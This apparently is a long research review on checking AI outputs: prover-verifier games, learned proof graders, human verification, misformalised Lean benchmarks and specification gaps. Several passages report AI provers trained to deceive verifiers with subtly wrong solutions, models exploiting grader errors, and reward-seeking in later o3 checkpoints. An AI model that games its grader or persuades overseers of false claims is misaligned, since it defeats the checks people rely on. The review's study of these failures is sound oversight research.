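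One task used 10 × 10 grids, each containing a plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier had to decide whether the plus was a particular colour, but it could process only part of the grid. When the plus was that colour, the prover learned to send its location. When it wasn't, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and answered "no".

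A verifier can also score well by noticing a habit of its prover, such as a different style of message for false claims, without checking anything. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and went on training the prover, then searched directly for the most persuasive messages. The frozen verifier still accepted every true claim. It rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of those backed by the optimised messages. A verifier that had trained with a cooperative prover accepted every false claim. (The paper's tables label these rates "precision", but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. They must be the share of false claims rejected.)

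### Why the verifier has to commit first

Training may settle at an equilibrium, where neither network can do better by changing its strategy. Whether an equilibrium guarantees completeness and soundness depends on which network commits to a strategy first.

If the prover commits to a strategy first and half of all claims are true, the verifier can adapt to that strategy. Any message that the prover sends only for true claims then also reveals which claims are false. The prover's penalty grows steeply as the verifier becomes confident of a "no", so the prover does best to send the same empty message every time, which leaves the verifier unable to do better than chance.

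If the verifier commits first, it might choose the rule "answer yes only if there is a plus of the right colour at the location I receive". The prover can then do no better than send the true location. The verifier would do worse with a rule that has a loophole, because the prover would exploit it. So if a complete and sound rule is available, every equilibrium uses one.

If both commit at once, they can get stuck. A verifier that ignores all messages gives the prover no reason to send useful ones, and a prover that sends noise gives the verifier no reason to listen. Paradise sums up the possibilities for proofs that consist of a single message:

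| Who commits first | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Is every complete and sound pair an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | yes | yes |
| Prover | no | no |
| Both at once | no | yes |

The verifier must also commit to a strategy before it receives the problem. Otherwise it can choose "always answer yes" for a problem whose answer is yes, and it never learns to check.

Finding a verifier-first equilibrium takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn and used the frozen-verifier tests to check whether this had produced one.

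Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, point out that the verifier-first guarantee assumes a soundness error of zero. If some error is allowed, they argue, a verifier that minimises its average loss may favour a common kind of true claim and accept rarer false ones. They instead score the verifier on its worst inputs, adding its highest chance of rejecting a true claim to its highest chance of accepting a false one. With this score, the approximate verifier-first equilibria are exactly the valid proof systems, meaning those in which the two errors sum to less than 1. But a finite sample may not include the worst inputs, and their experiments didn't train on this score.

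### Grade-school mathematics

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues played the game with OpenAI's language models on school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, they first trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained a much larger prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and the "sneaky" prover for convincing it with incorrect ones. The next round's verifier also learned from these solutions.

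Kirchner and colleagues relaxed the definition of soundness to require only that the verifier resist provers from the same family of models, and they could test only a few kinds of attack. The verifiers improved by that measure. Verifiers with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack after the initial round, for as long as the attacks ran. Those with a thousandth remained exploitable until the fourth round. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes more easily.

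Human contractors also checked the solutions, with 45 seconds for each one. When the prover had trained only to get the right answer, its solutions gradually became unintelligible, and the contractors grew slower and less accurate. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge, while the sneaky prover's became harder because their errors were subtler. The finding about the sneaky prover comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but if it holds up, training against a small verifier also teaches a model to write errors that people miss.

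The helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work. One model solves the problem, and a "translator" rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check but keeps the same answer. The solver got 57.0% of problems right on its own and 56.9% with the translator, while a prover trained in the older way got 22.3%. They suggest that part of this gap may arise because the older kind of prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

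The translations became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check. The translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, which here were 43% of the total, so the method is safe only if the verifier rejects their translations. The accuracy figures don't measure whether it does.

### Verifiers that ask questions

In these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day also let the verifier ask questions. In a small experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were the same apart from their labels. It could pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. Verifiers that could ask questions learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly, while those that received only a single message from the prover did no better than before.

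The larger experiment was closer to ordinary work. It used programming problems described in English, each with two human-written solutions, and a language model inserted a subtle bug into one of the two. The typical bug changed only seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. The best protocols raised the verifier's accuracy by about 11% compared with a verifier trained alone.

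Some of that gain may have come from the training method. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true label during training, the verifier working alone also became much more accurate. They also counted how many programs a verifier misjudged in all ten attempts, as a rough measure of its worst case. Most protocols did better than the lone verifier on this measure, which is more encouraging for soundness than the average-case result. However, ten attempts by one trained prover cover very few of the arguments a prover could make.

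All these experiments used tasks with an independent check: a stored answer, a known colour or a set of test cases. The researchers needed this check to train the verifier and to count its mistakes. A question such as whether a contract is fair has no such check, so nobody can count false acceptances in the same way.

### Graders for written proofs

Mathematical proofs in English are a middle case, because experts usually agree on whether they are correct but formal proof checkers can't read them. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a grader for such proofs, built for its DeepSeekMath-V2 model. Experts marked a collection of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train the grader to give the same marks.

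A grader can earn that reward by giving the right mark for an invented reason. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the faults the grader listed were real. The average quality score of the grader's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while its marks stayed about as accurate. The checking model assigned those quality scores, so they are weaker evidence than agreement with experts would be. The grader then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs, which created an incentive for that model to exploit errors the grader missed.

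### What labelled examples can guarantee

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) derives how many examples a learner needs before it can trust a verifier of step-by-step arguments. The learner chooses from N candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. For example, if an argument can use 20 rules of inference, only some of which are valid, each possible set of valid rules gives one candidate, so N is 2²⁰, or about a million.

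| Kind of verifier | What it promises | What it learns from | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | errs on at most a fraction ε of arguments like those in training | arguments marked with their first faulty step | about (log N)/ε |
| Trustable, few correct proofs | on all but a fraction ε of problems, accepts every reference proof and nothing else | problems with all their reference proofs | about (log N)/ε |
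| Trustable, many correct proofs | never accepts a faulty proof; on all but a fraction ε of problems, rejects at most a fraction η of correct ones | problems with one correct proof each | up to about N/(ηε) |

A simple verifier needs few training examples. If it is chosen from a million candidate verifiers, about 1,700 marked arguments are enough for an error rate of 1%, with a 5% chance of failure. But this guarantee covers only arguments from the training distribution, so it fails when the prover adapts. If the verifier reports a fault in step 5, a language model will rewrite step 5 and try again. The new argument comes from a different distribution, shaped partly by the verifier's feedback. Even if the verifier accepted each faulty attempt with an independent probability of 1%, it would accept at least one of 100 such attempts 63% of the time.

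The guarantee for trustable verifiers holds whatever the prover writes. If each problem has only a few correct proofs, the number of training problems needed to learn a trustable verifier is no larger than the number of training arguments needed to learn a simple one. The learner needs every reference proof for each training problem and treats any departure from them as a mistake, so the resulting verifier also rejects valid proofs that take another route.

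If there is only one reference proof and the verifier rejects the first departure from it, a prover can use the verifier to find the proof. At each point, the prover tries possible next steps until the verifier accepts one. With 1,000 possible steps at each point and a proof 100 steps long, this takes at most 100,000 queries. So when there are few possible steps, such a verifier is about as hard to learn as a model that writes the proofs.

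Most real problems have many correct proofs, and the learner sees only a few of them. It can still avoid all false acceptances by accepting an argument only if every candidate verifier that fits the examples accepts it. However, the bound on the number of examples is large, about 700 million for a million candidates with ε = 1% and η = 10%.

Balcan and colleagues prove that some classes of verifiers need a number of examples proportional to N. Suppose each candidate verifier forbids a different group of arguments and accepts the rest. A correct proof from one group eliminates only the candidate that forbids that group. The learner therefore needs correct proofs from a large share of the groups before it can safely accept even half of the correct arguments.

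The 20 rules of inference are much easier to learn, because the learner can allow only the rules that have appeared in correct proofs, so the number of examples it needs is proportional to 20 rather than to a million. Formal logic naturally has this kind of structure, but nobody has shown that a language model used as a judge has anything like it. Even a tiny neural network has so many possible settings that a bound proportional to N is useless. The theorems also assume that one of the candidates is perfect, which may not be true for English arguments.

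### A person as the verifier

Zhang and colleagues put a person in the verifier's place and allow for human error. Their guarantee against false claims rests on two numbers. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, whatever the model replies. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person does carry out the check correctly. If every botched check lets the false claim through, the claim passes with probability at most

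1 − c(1 − q).

The review starts with a score of 1. Each passed check divides the score by the probability that a false claim would pass it. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to everything the person has asked.

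Rūsiņš Freivalds's test for matrix multiplication shows how this can work. Given a claim that C is the product of matrices A and B, the reviewer picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. A wrong product fails each check with probability at least 1/2 if the arithmetic is correct. If the reviewer does the arithmetic correctly 95% of the time, a false claim passes each check with probability at most 0.525. Five passes bring the score to about 25, above the 20 needed for δ = 5%. A true claim passes all five checks at least 77% of the time, provided the model always answers properly.

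Random checking works less well on the conference schedule that Zhang and colleagues use as their main example. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one, a random check finds the fault only 1% of the time. With the same reviewer, accepting the schedule takes 314 passed checks, about three times as many as checking every requirement once. Random checks save work only if an error shows up in a large share of them. Arithmetic can spread an error across many checks, but one bad step in a long English argument usually doesn't show up in many of them.

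Nobody has yet measured q or c for people who review language models' arguments. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on two sets of difficult exam questions, with a second language model as the verifier. For some pairs of models but not others, answers that the verifier accepted without asking for a revision were more accurate than the rest. In two stress tests, the prover was told to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences, but this is far from a bound that holds for every prover. People may not do better, since the same paper cites a fact-checking experiment in which a language model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

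### Training against an imperfect judge

A prover trained against a learned verifier will search for the verifier's mistakes even without being told to. In one attack, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answers were correct. They counted the attack as a success if fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were still correct. It succeeded against the smaller verifiers in the early rounds, so the prover had learned to write persuasive solutions that were mostly wrong.

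Reinforcement learning can also change what a model tries to do. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another, then observed which it chose. Versions from later in training more often chose the behavior the grader favored.

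This experiment covered one run of one model and didn't measure false acceptances, but it suggests that a learned verifier will face more pressure as training goes on. A model whose goal is correct proofs and a model whose goal is high marks behave alike where the grader is right, so training doesn't favor either there, but the second scores higher where the grader is wrong. The difference matters much less with a sound verifier, because it accepts only correct answers.

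### Where average-case soundness is enough

A learned verifier with a known error rate is still useful if the prover cannot exploit it. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones, and a model that never trained against it gets half its proofs right. Then 95% of the accepted proofs are correct, up from 50% of all proofs. The grader's acceptance is much less reliable on harder problems. If the model gets only one proof in 100 right, about 16% of the accepted proofs are correct.

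A grader can also save work when a sound verifier makes the final decision. It could choose which of 1,000 informal proofs an agent should try to write in Lean. If it chose badly, the agent would only waste computing time.

For other uses, the developer has to measure false acceptances on outputs from the prover that people will use. If experts find 300 wrong proofs among these outputs and the grader accepted none of them, the developer can be 95% confident that the grader accepts fewer than 1% of that prover's wrong proofs. This is a manageable amount of expert work, but it has to be repeated with new proofs whenever the prover is trained further or receives the grader's feedback.

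## Audits of the statements and specifications that people write

A learned verifier sometimes misjudges a wrong answer and accepts it. A sound verifier can also accept an answer that its user would call wrong, if the specification leaves something out. Suppose a program has to sort a list, and the specification only requires that no item in the output be larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order, and a proof checker will accept a valid proof that it does.

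The author might notice this and also require the output to contain the same values as the input. A program could still turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2], which has the same values but is missing a 2. To describe sorting, the specification has to require that each value appear equally often in both lists. With either faulty specification, the verifier is sound for some ground truth F* other than sorting.

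Expert reviewers miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it. The correct version also requires every shared element to appear in the result. An automatic test found this gap and several other errors that the reviewers had missed.

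A specification usually has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the right outputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. If the postcondition doesn't require the position to be the first, a wrong program can pass. If it doesn't allow for the number being missing from the list, no correct program can pass, and the programmer will probably find out why. An overly strict precondition is harder to notice. If it requires each number to be strictly larger than the one before, a correct program still passes, but the proof doesn't cover lists with repeated numbers.

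### Mathematical problems in Lean

Researchers test AI provers on problems that people or models have translated into Lean. Lean's kernel can't detect a misformalisation, which is a formal statement that doesn't express the intended problem.

The miniF2F benchmark has 488 problems, many of them from mathematics competitions. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found discrepancies between the English and Lean versions of more than half of them, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems were impossible to prove because of mistakes such as a missing bracket. Many others were too easy. For example, where a competition required contestants to find a number, the Lean version might give the number and require only a proof that it was right.

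Translations that simplify the original problems inflate scores. Ospanov and colleagues gave the English problems to a translation model paired with a prover. Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems, but the score fell to 49.2% when proofs of greatly simplified problems earned no credit.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, including miniF2F. The checks produced 4,833 warnings for about 10,000 problems, counting each version of a problem separately. Many of the warnings may be harmless, but 398 came with a machine-checkable proof that something was wrong. Half of these were in one benchmark, ProverBench, which had entered statements as axioms, so a prover could "prove" such a statement by citing it.

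Some errors come from Lean's conventions. In Lean, 2 − 3 and 2/0 are both 0 for natural numbers, so a formula can look right and mean something else. One problem concerned the smallest period of a sequence, so its Lean version assumed that no smaller number was a period. But 0 counts as a period in Lean, because shifting a sequence by 0 leaves it unchanged. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could prove the statement without doing the intended mathematics.

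Other errors are already in the English text. ProverBench states that the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x, but the source had swapped x and u. For n = 0, the stated formula gives x = 1 and y = 2, which makes x² + y² − 1 equal to 4 and 4xy equal to 8.

Auditors can also make mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a Lean statement about linear maps as faulty because it omits the textbook's condition that the space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. But the theorem is true without that condition, because the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, supplies the subspace it needs. The Lean version is therefore a stronger theorem than the textbook's.

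### Open problems

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, led by Google DeepMind, of 7,559 Lean statements, most of them taken from research mathematics. Its maintainers have fixed 291 misformalisations:

| Source of the error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The Lean version changes or omits something in the text | 140 | a missing condition made the statement false |
| A Lean type or operation behaves unexpectedly | 103 | "all coefficients are odd" included the zeros beyond a polynomial's last term |
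| The text relies on an unstated convention | 23 | a question about large numbers became one about all numbers |
| Someone copied the original problem wrongly | 15 | "equal to" replaced "at most" |
| The author misused Lean's syntax | 9 | a misplaced bracket |
| The original problem contains a mathematical error | 1 | Erdős Problem 728 |

The error in the polynomial example is easy to miss. The coefficients of 3x² + x + 5 are all odd, but in Lean the polynomial also has a coefficient of 0 for x³, x⁴ and every higher power. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition, which required every coefficient to be odd.

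Lean experts who know the subject review every contribution, but a later audit of 100 statements, about half of them simple supporting facts, found at least 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable and three were too weak. An unprovable statement wastes a prover's time, while a weak one can make people think someone has solved the real problem. The 3% rate of weak statements is therefore more relevant to a user who relies on accepted proofs than the 14% rate of all mismatches.

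Experts can also describe the same proof differently, and the kernel accepts it under either description. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, solved Erdős Problem 124 by exploiting a weaker version than Erdős had intended. *Formal Conjectures* lists the proof among its successes and mentions only an unintended extra condition, which the proof didn't use.

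### Where verified software failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers and has to keep them consistent when messages get lost or computers crash. The researchers found 16 bugs:

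| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols for keeping the copies consistent | 0 | |
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | a server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | an interruption could let an incorrect program pass |
| Specifications | 2 | a server could carry out the same request twice |

The protocols are hard to program correctly, and ordinary systems have many bugs in their protocol code, so the proofs did achieve something. The 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about its environment. One server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. The proofs relied on unproven assumptions about what the connecting code would do.

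One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet, one of the three systems. A computer that gets no reply resends its request, so the server has to recognise duplicates. IronFleet did this correctly, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that the consistency standard, as they understood it, didn't include this property. They added a comment to the code to say so.

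Tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, show a similar pattern. Researchers have found thousands of bugs in ordinary compilers by giving them randomly generated programs. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues ran such tests on CompCert for about six processor-years and found none of the optimisation bugs they had found in every other compiler they tested. They did find faults in parts the proof didn't cover and in CompCert's description of a processor's instructions, which omitted a limit on the size of a number.

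### What seL4 took

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the small core that controls a computer's memory and separates its programs from one another. Its developers proved that the C code does what an abstract specification describes. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 verified lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) breaks down the work, mostly with rough estimates:

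| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Designing and programming the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Executable specification | 3 person-months |
| Proofs specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years |

The two specifications took seven person-months, about 5% of the combined effort on specifications and seL4-specific proofs. These figures probably understate the work of deciding what the kernel should do. The executable specification took only three months because a program translated it from a working prototype, and the two person-years spent on the prototype are counted in the first row.

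A new requirement can also force people to revise a specification that was good enough before. The developers later proved that seL4 keeps one program's data secret from another. The abstract specification had left some choices open, and a kernel could leak a secret if the secret influenced such a choice. Removing the open choices and repairing the existing proofs took 18.5 person-months, more than four times the effort of writing the abstract specification. The secrecy proofs took another 20.4 person-months.

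Even the revised specification leaves out time. A program might still learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes, and the proofs give very little assurance about that. Anyone who wants to use seL4 has to decide whether such leaks matter for their purpose.

### Letting a model translate

Autoformalisation could save people from writing formal statements, but they would still need to know whether a translation is faithful, or means the same as the original. Lean only checks that a translation compiles, so *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of graduate mathematics, counts a translation as correct only if it compiles and is faithful.

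A common automatic test of faithfulness uses one model to translate the Lean statement back into English and another to compare the result with the original. Ospanov and colleagues checked this method by hand on the miniF2F test problems. It approved 97.5% of the Lean translations by a model called Herald, but human reviewers approved only 62.7%. For a better translation model, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

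*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) combines reading back with tests that run the formal condition on generated inputs. This should catch more errors than either method alone, since the two have different weaknesses. But the right interpretation of an assertion can depend on what the user wants. Somebody documenting a program may prefer the interpretation that the program satisfies, while somebody looking for bugs may prefer the one that it violates.

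Reading a specification back to a person shows them the conditions it contains but not the ones it is missing. The faulty sorting specification becomes "the output is in ascending order", which sounds like a description of sorting. A user is more likely to notice the problem if asked whether an empty list would be an acceptable result for [3, 1, 2].

More recent models still miss many errors. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 460 pairs of English and Lean statements, provided with the definitions they depend on. The models had to match phrases between the two statements and mark the mismatches. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found every mismatch in only 34.3% of the faulty statements. It scored 47.8% for finding mismatches on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The scoring is strict, since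 a model that spots an error but marks too long a phrase gets only partial credit.

The models were also overconfident. In a second set, the researchers withheld the surrounding text, which made some translations faithful under one reasonable interpretation and unfaithful under another. GPT-6 Astra recognised only 28.2% of these as undecidable.

People also find this work hard. One translation in the set is of a textbook theorem about spaces over either the real or the complex numbers. The Lean version covered only spaces over the complex numbers, yet it appeared in an expert-made benchmark until other experts corrected it. Four specialists spent about eight person-months labelling the data, or between two and three hours per statement.

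Mistakes in such labels can reverse the result of an experiment. *Fyan* (2026) compares two automatic judges on 300 pairs of statements that experts had labelled. Under the original labels, only the simpler judge was right on 45 pairs, and only the more complex judge was right on 22. After the labels were verified, the figures were 24 and 43. The more complex judge cost about 20 times as much, but still only about two US cents per pair.

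### Specifications drafted by models

Results for software depend heavily on the difficulty of the task. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that language models wrote specifications for 110 Dafny programs, and 106 of these specifications were logically equivalent to the experts' versions. Claude Opus 4.5 repaired the other four after tests exposed the errors.

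Agarwal and colleagues set harder tasks, based on 581 programming-contest problems. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of them, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Newer models would probably do better, but one comparison suggests that writing specifications is a separate skill from programming. On 187 problems where GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a wrong specification, it wrote a correct Python program for 153. It evidently understood what those 153 problems required well enough to program a solution, but failed to state the requirements formally.

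When a model drafts a specification, the user still has to decide whether it is right. This may be harder than writing one, because the draft is in a formal language that the user may not be able to read.

### Good and bad examples

People can test a specification without reading it by checking whether it accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones. The faulty sorting specification accepts every correctly sorted list, so tests that use only correct results will miss the error. Testing it with the input [3, 1, 2] and an empty output reveals the error, because the specification accepts that wrong result too.

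Agarwal and colleagues got their bad examples from a contest website where participants try to break one another's programs. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed on all the good examples for 77% of the problems, but on both the good and bad examples for only 58%. GPT-5.3-Codex also judged 191 of its own faulty specifications and approved 49, missing errors that the tests had found.

The contest website already had a program that could tell right answers from wrong ones. Most users don't, so they have to label the examples themselves. TiCoder, a tool Lahiri helped to develop, reduces this work by writing several candidate programs and looking for inputs on which they disagree. For example, a user who requests a program to find the shared elements of two lists might have to decide whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards the programs that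 keep duplicates. The user still has to exercise judgement, but on a concrete case rather than a formula. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

Some pipelines try to audit specifications without the user. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), a language model decides whether a specification would accept a bad example and, if so, tries to prove it. A successful proof shows that the specification is too weak. But a specification also passes if the model overlooks the problem or fails to find the proof, so a pass is much weaker evidence than a failure.

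Another method is to damage a working program and see whether it still passes verification, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. This finds gaps in the specification without labelled examples. But a person has to decide whether each gap is a mistake, and in IronFleet's case the experts disagreed.

Mathematicians use similar tests. *Formal Conjectures* includes 2,144 simple statements that check whether definitions behave as they should. Its maintainers also run AI provers on the open problems and inspect anything that the provers prove or disprove. They report that most of these results come from incorrectly formalised statements, so better provers make faulty statements easier to find. The method finds errors that make a problem easy or false, but it can miss errors that leave the problem hard.

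### Comparing two versions

If experts have already checked one statement, proving that a second is equivalent to it makes the second equally trustworthy. This is the most reliable of the remedies because a proof kernel can check the proof. For example, an early version of one benchmark spelled out the definition of a "perfect set", and a later version used the definition that Mathlib had since adopted. A proof that the two versions are equivalent would guarantee that the change hadn't altered the problem.

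Comparing two people's specifications can also expose errors when nobody has checked either one. Suppose one requires sorting to preserve how often each value appears, and the other requires it only to preserve which values appear. An attempt to prove them equivalent will fail on lists with repeated values, which shows where the two differ.

Even if the proof succeeds, both versions may be wrong in the same way, especially when the same model writes both. Human-written references can also be wrong, as many in the CLEVER benchmark arguably are, and proving that another version is equivalent to one of those would only show that it has the same error.

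*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) proposes a related check that doesn't need a second complete version. A model reads the English statement and lists facts that should or shouldn't follow from it, and the method then tests whether they follow from the formal statement. For example, the case n = 1 should follow from a theorem about all positive numbers. This could catch a wrong domain or a missing condition, but the model may misread the English in the same way as whoever wrote the formal statement.

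### Whether specification becomes the main cost

Agarwal and colleagues argue that as models get better at writing programs and proofs, specification becomes the bottleneck. Lahiri makes a similar argument and adds that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right. For seL4, the proofs took 11 person-years and the two specifications took seven person-months. If AI cut the proof work by a factor of 100 and the specification work stayed the same, the proofs would take a little over one person-month, and specification would rise from 5% to about 84% of the combined work.

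But the total time for a project like seL4 would have fallen from more than 11 years to about eight months. Specification can become the largest part of the work simply because everything else takes much less effort than before.

The opposing argument is that people can check a short statement once and then use it many times. Mathlib already contained the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge and Claude proved it. *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations used the collection's existing statement with only technical changes. Other statements in the collection served to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (about polynomial maps) and the solution of the Hopf problem (about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere). Because people had written these statements beforehand, nobody could adjust them to suit the proofs.

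Short statements are safest when they use simple definitions. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes conjectures about whole-number sequences as relatively low-risk because they mostly need only integers and elementary operations. Statements about more complicated objects, such as the Hodge conjecture, may depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Reusing definitions also spreads mistakes. Feng and colleagues point out that an error in an early definition can make whole sections of a later theory unusable, although more people have the chance to notice an error in a widely used definition.

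Some software can benefit from reuse in the same way. A correct specification of sorting works for every sorting program. Lahiri describes a system that helped produce verified parsers for 20 standard network formats, which many programs need to read. A well-chosen condition on a whole data structure can also replace hundreds of specifications for separate functions.

The argument from reuse is strongest for mathematics and standard software components. It is much weaker for a company's payroll system, which follows rules that few other companies share and that change every year. Lahiri notes that most programming is changing existing code, so people would have to keep revising the specification too. Most experiments with model-written specifications use short, self-contained functions, and they don't measure how long people would need to check the specification of a large system that keeps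 changing.

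## Estimates of how much scientific and economic work admits certificates

The reach of self-proving models depends on how much of the world's work a program can check. In payroll, a program can confirm that the deductions add up, but an accountant has to judge whether an unusual payment counts as salary, and the company may find out only years later whether the tax authorities agree. Nobody appears to have published a census of tasks that have a sound verifier, so any estimate has to rely on indirect evidence.

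Four levels of checkability cover most tasks:

- Sound certificate: a program accepts only results that meet a written specification.
- Partial automatic test: a program catches some wrong results but accepts others.
- Expert judgement: people have to decide whether the result is good, and they may disagree.
- Outcome known only later: nobody can tell until something happens in the world.

| Field | Sound certificate | Partial automatic test | Expert judgement | Outcome known only later |
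|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | a Lean proof is valid | a conjecture holds for the first million numbers | a theorem is interesting | other mathematicians build on it |
| Chip design | two circuits always behave alike | a circuit works in simulations | a design will be easy to modify | most of the manufactured chips work |
| Logistics | a route meets every delivery time | a plan copes with last year's orders | a rota is fair to drivers | demand matches the forecast |
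| Software | a function meets its specification | a program passes its unit tests | a change is fit to merge | users keep using the product |
| Law | the payments in a contract add up | a search finds no undefined terms | a clause is fair | a court enforces the clause |
| Medicine | a dose follows the stated formula | a search finds no known drug interactions | an unclear scan shows a tumour | the patient recovers |
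| Experimental science | the reported averages match the data | software finds no duplicated images | an experiment tests the hypothesis | other laboratories get the same result |

Every field has entries at all four levels, but in law and medicine certificates cover only small parts of the work. Where the same kind of case recurs often, later outcomes can at least supply labels for PAC verification or an ordinary test.

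### Scores for 17,951 tasks

The closest thing to a census is *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), which estimates which work AI could learn through reinforcement learning. The study used 17,951 task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. An AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, classified 43.9% of the tasks as needing a physical body, and these were excluded. It then scored the remaining 10,045 from 1 to 10 on eight features, including ease of verification. A verification score of 1 means that even rare experts would disagree and there is nothing to inspect, while 10 means that a program can fully determine whether the result is right.

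The average score for verification was 5.2, lower than for any other feature except how much the task varies, and at least half the tasks scored 5 or less. The median score for whether the work produces something people can inspect was much higher, at 8. Most digital work therefore seems to produce something inspectable, such as a report or spreadsheet, but often without a clear rule for deciding whether it is right.

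With a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 2.1, at most about 16% of the verification scores can be a perfect 10, by the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality. That is at most about 9% of all tasks, including the physical ones.

Even the 9% figure may overstate how much work admits sound certificates. The paper's example of deterministic verification is checking that code compiles, but code that compiles can still do the wrong thing. The instructions also required the model to allow for methods that might arrive within five years, including better AI judges. But a task with a middling score may contain a step that a program can check perfectly.

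The scores are only an AI model's opinions of short descriptions. Two other models gave similar overall scores, but all three could share the same mistakes. The 9% limit also counts every task equally, whether it takes five minutes a month or most of the week. Some of the physical tasks are easy for a person to check, such as whether a dishwasher has left food on a plate, but not for a program that has only digital data.

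### How people grade professional work

Benchmarks of professional work are another kind of evidence, because automated grading would save their designers a lot of money. Nobody seems to have calculated what share of these benchmarks use automatic checks, but some of the best known rely on human graders.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. They should be easier to check than most work because they come with full instructions and leave out physical labour and anything that depends on communication between people. OpenAI still used human experts as its main graders. On 220 of the tasks, experts compared unlabelled results from people and models, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Each model received nine comparisons per task, so testing one model would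 take about 2,000 hours, or a working year, if experts made every comparison separately.

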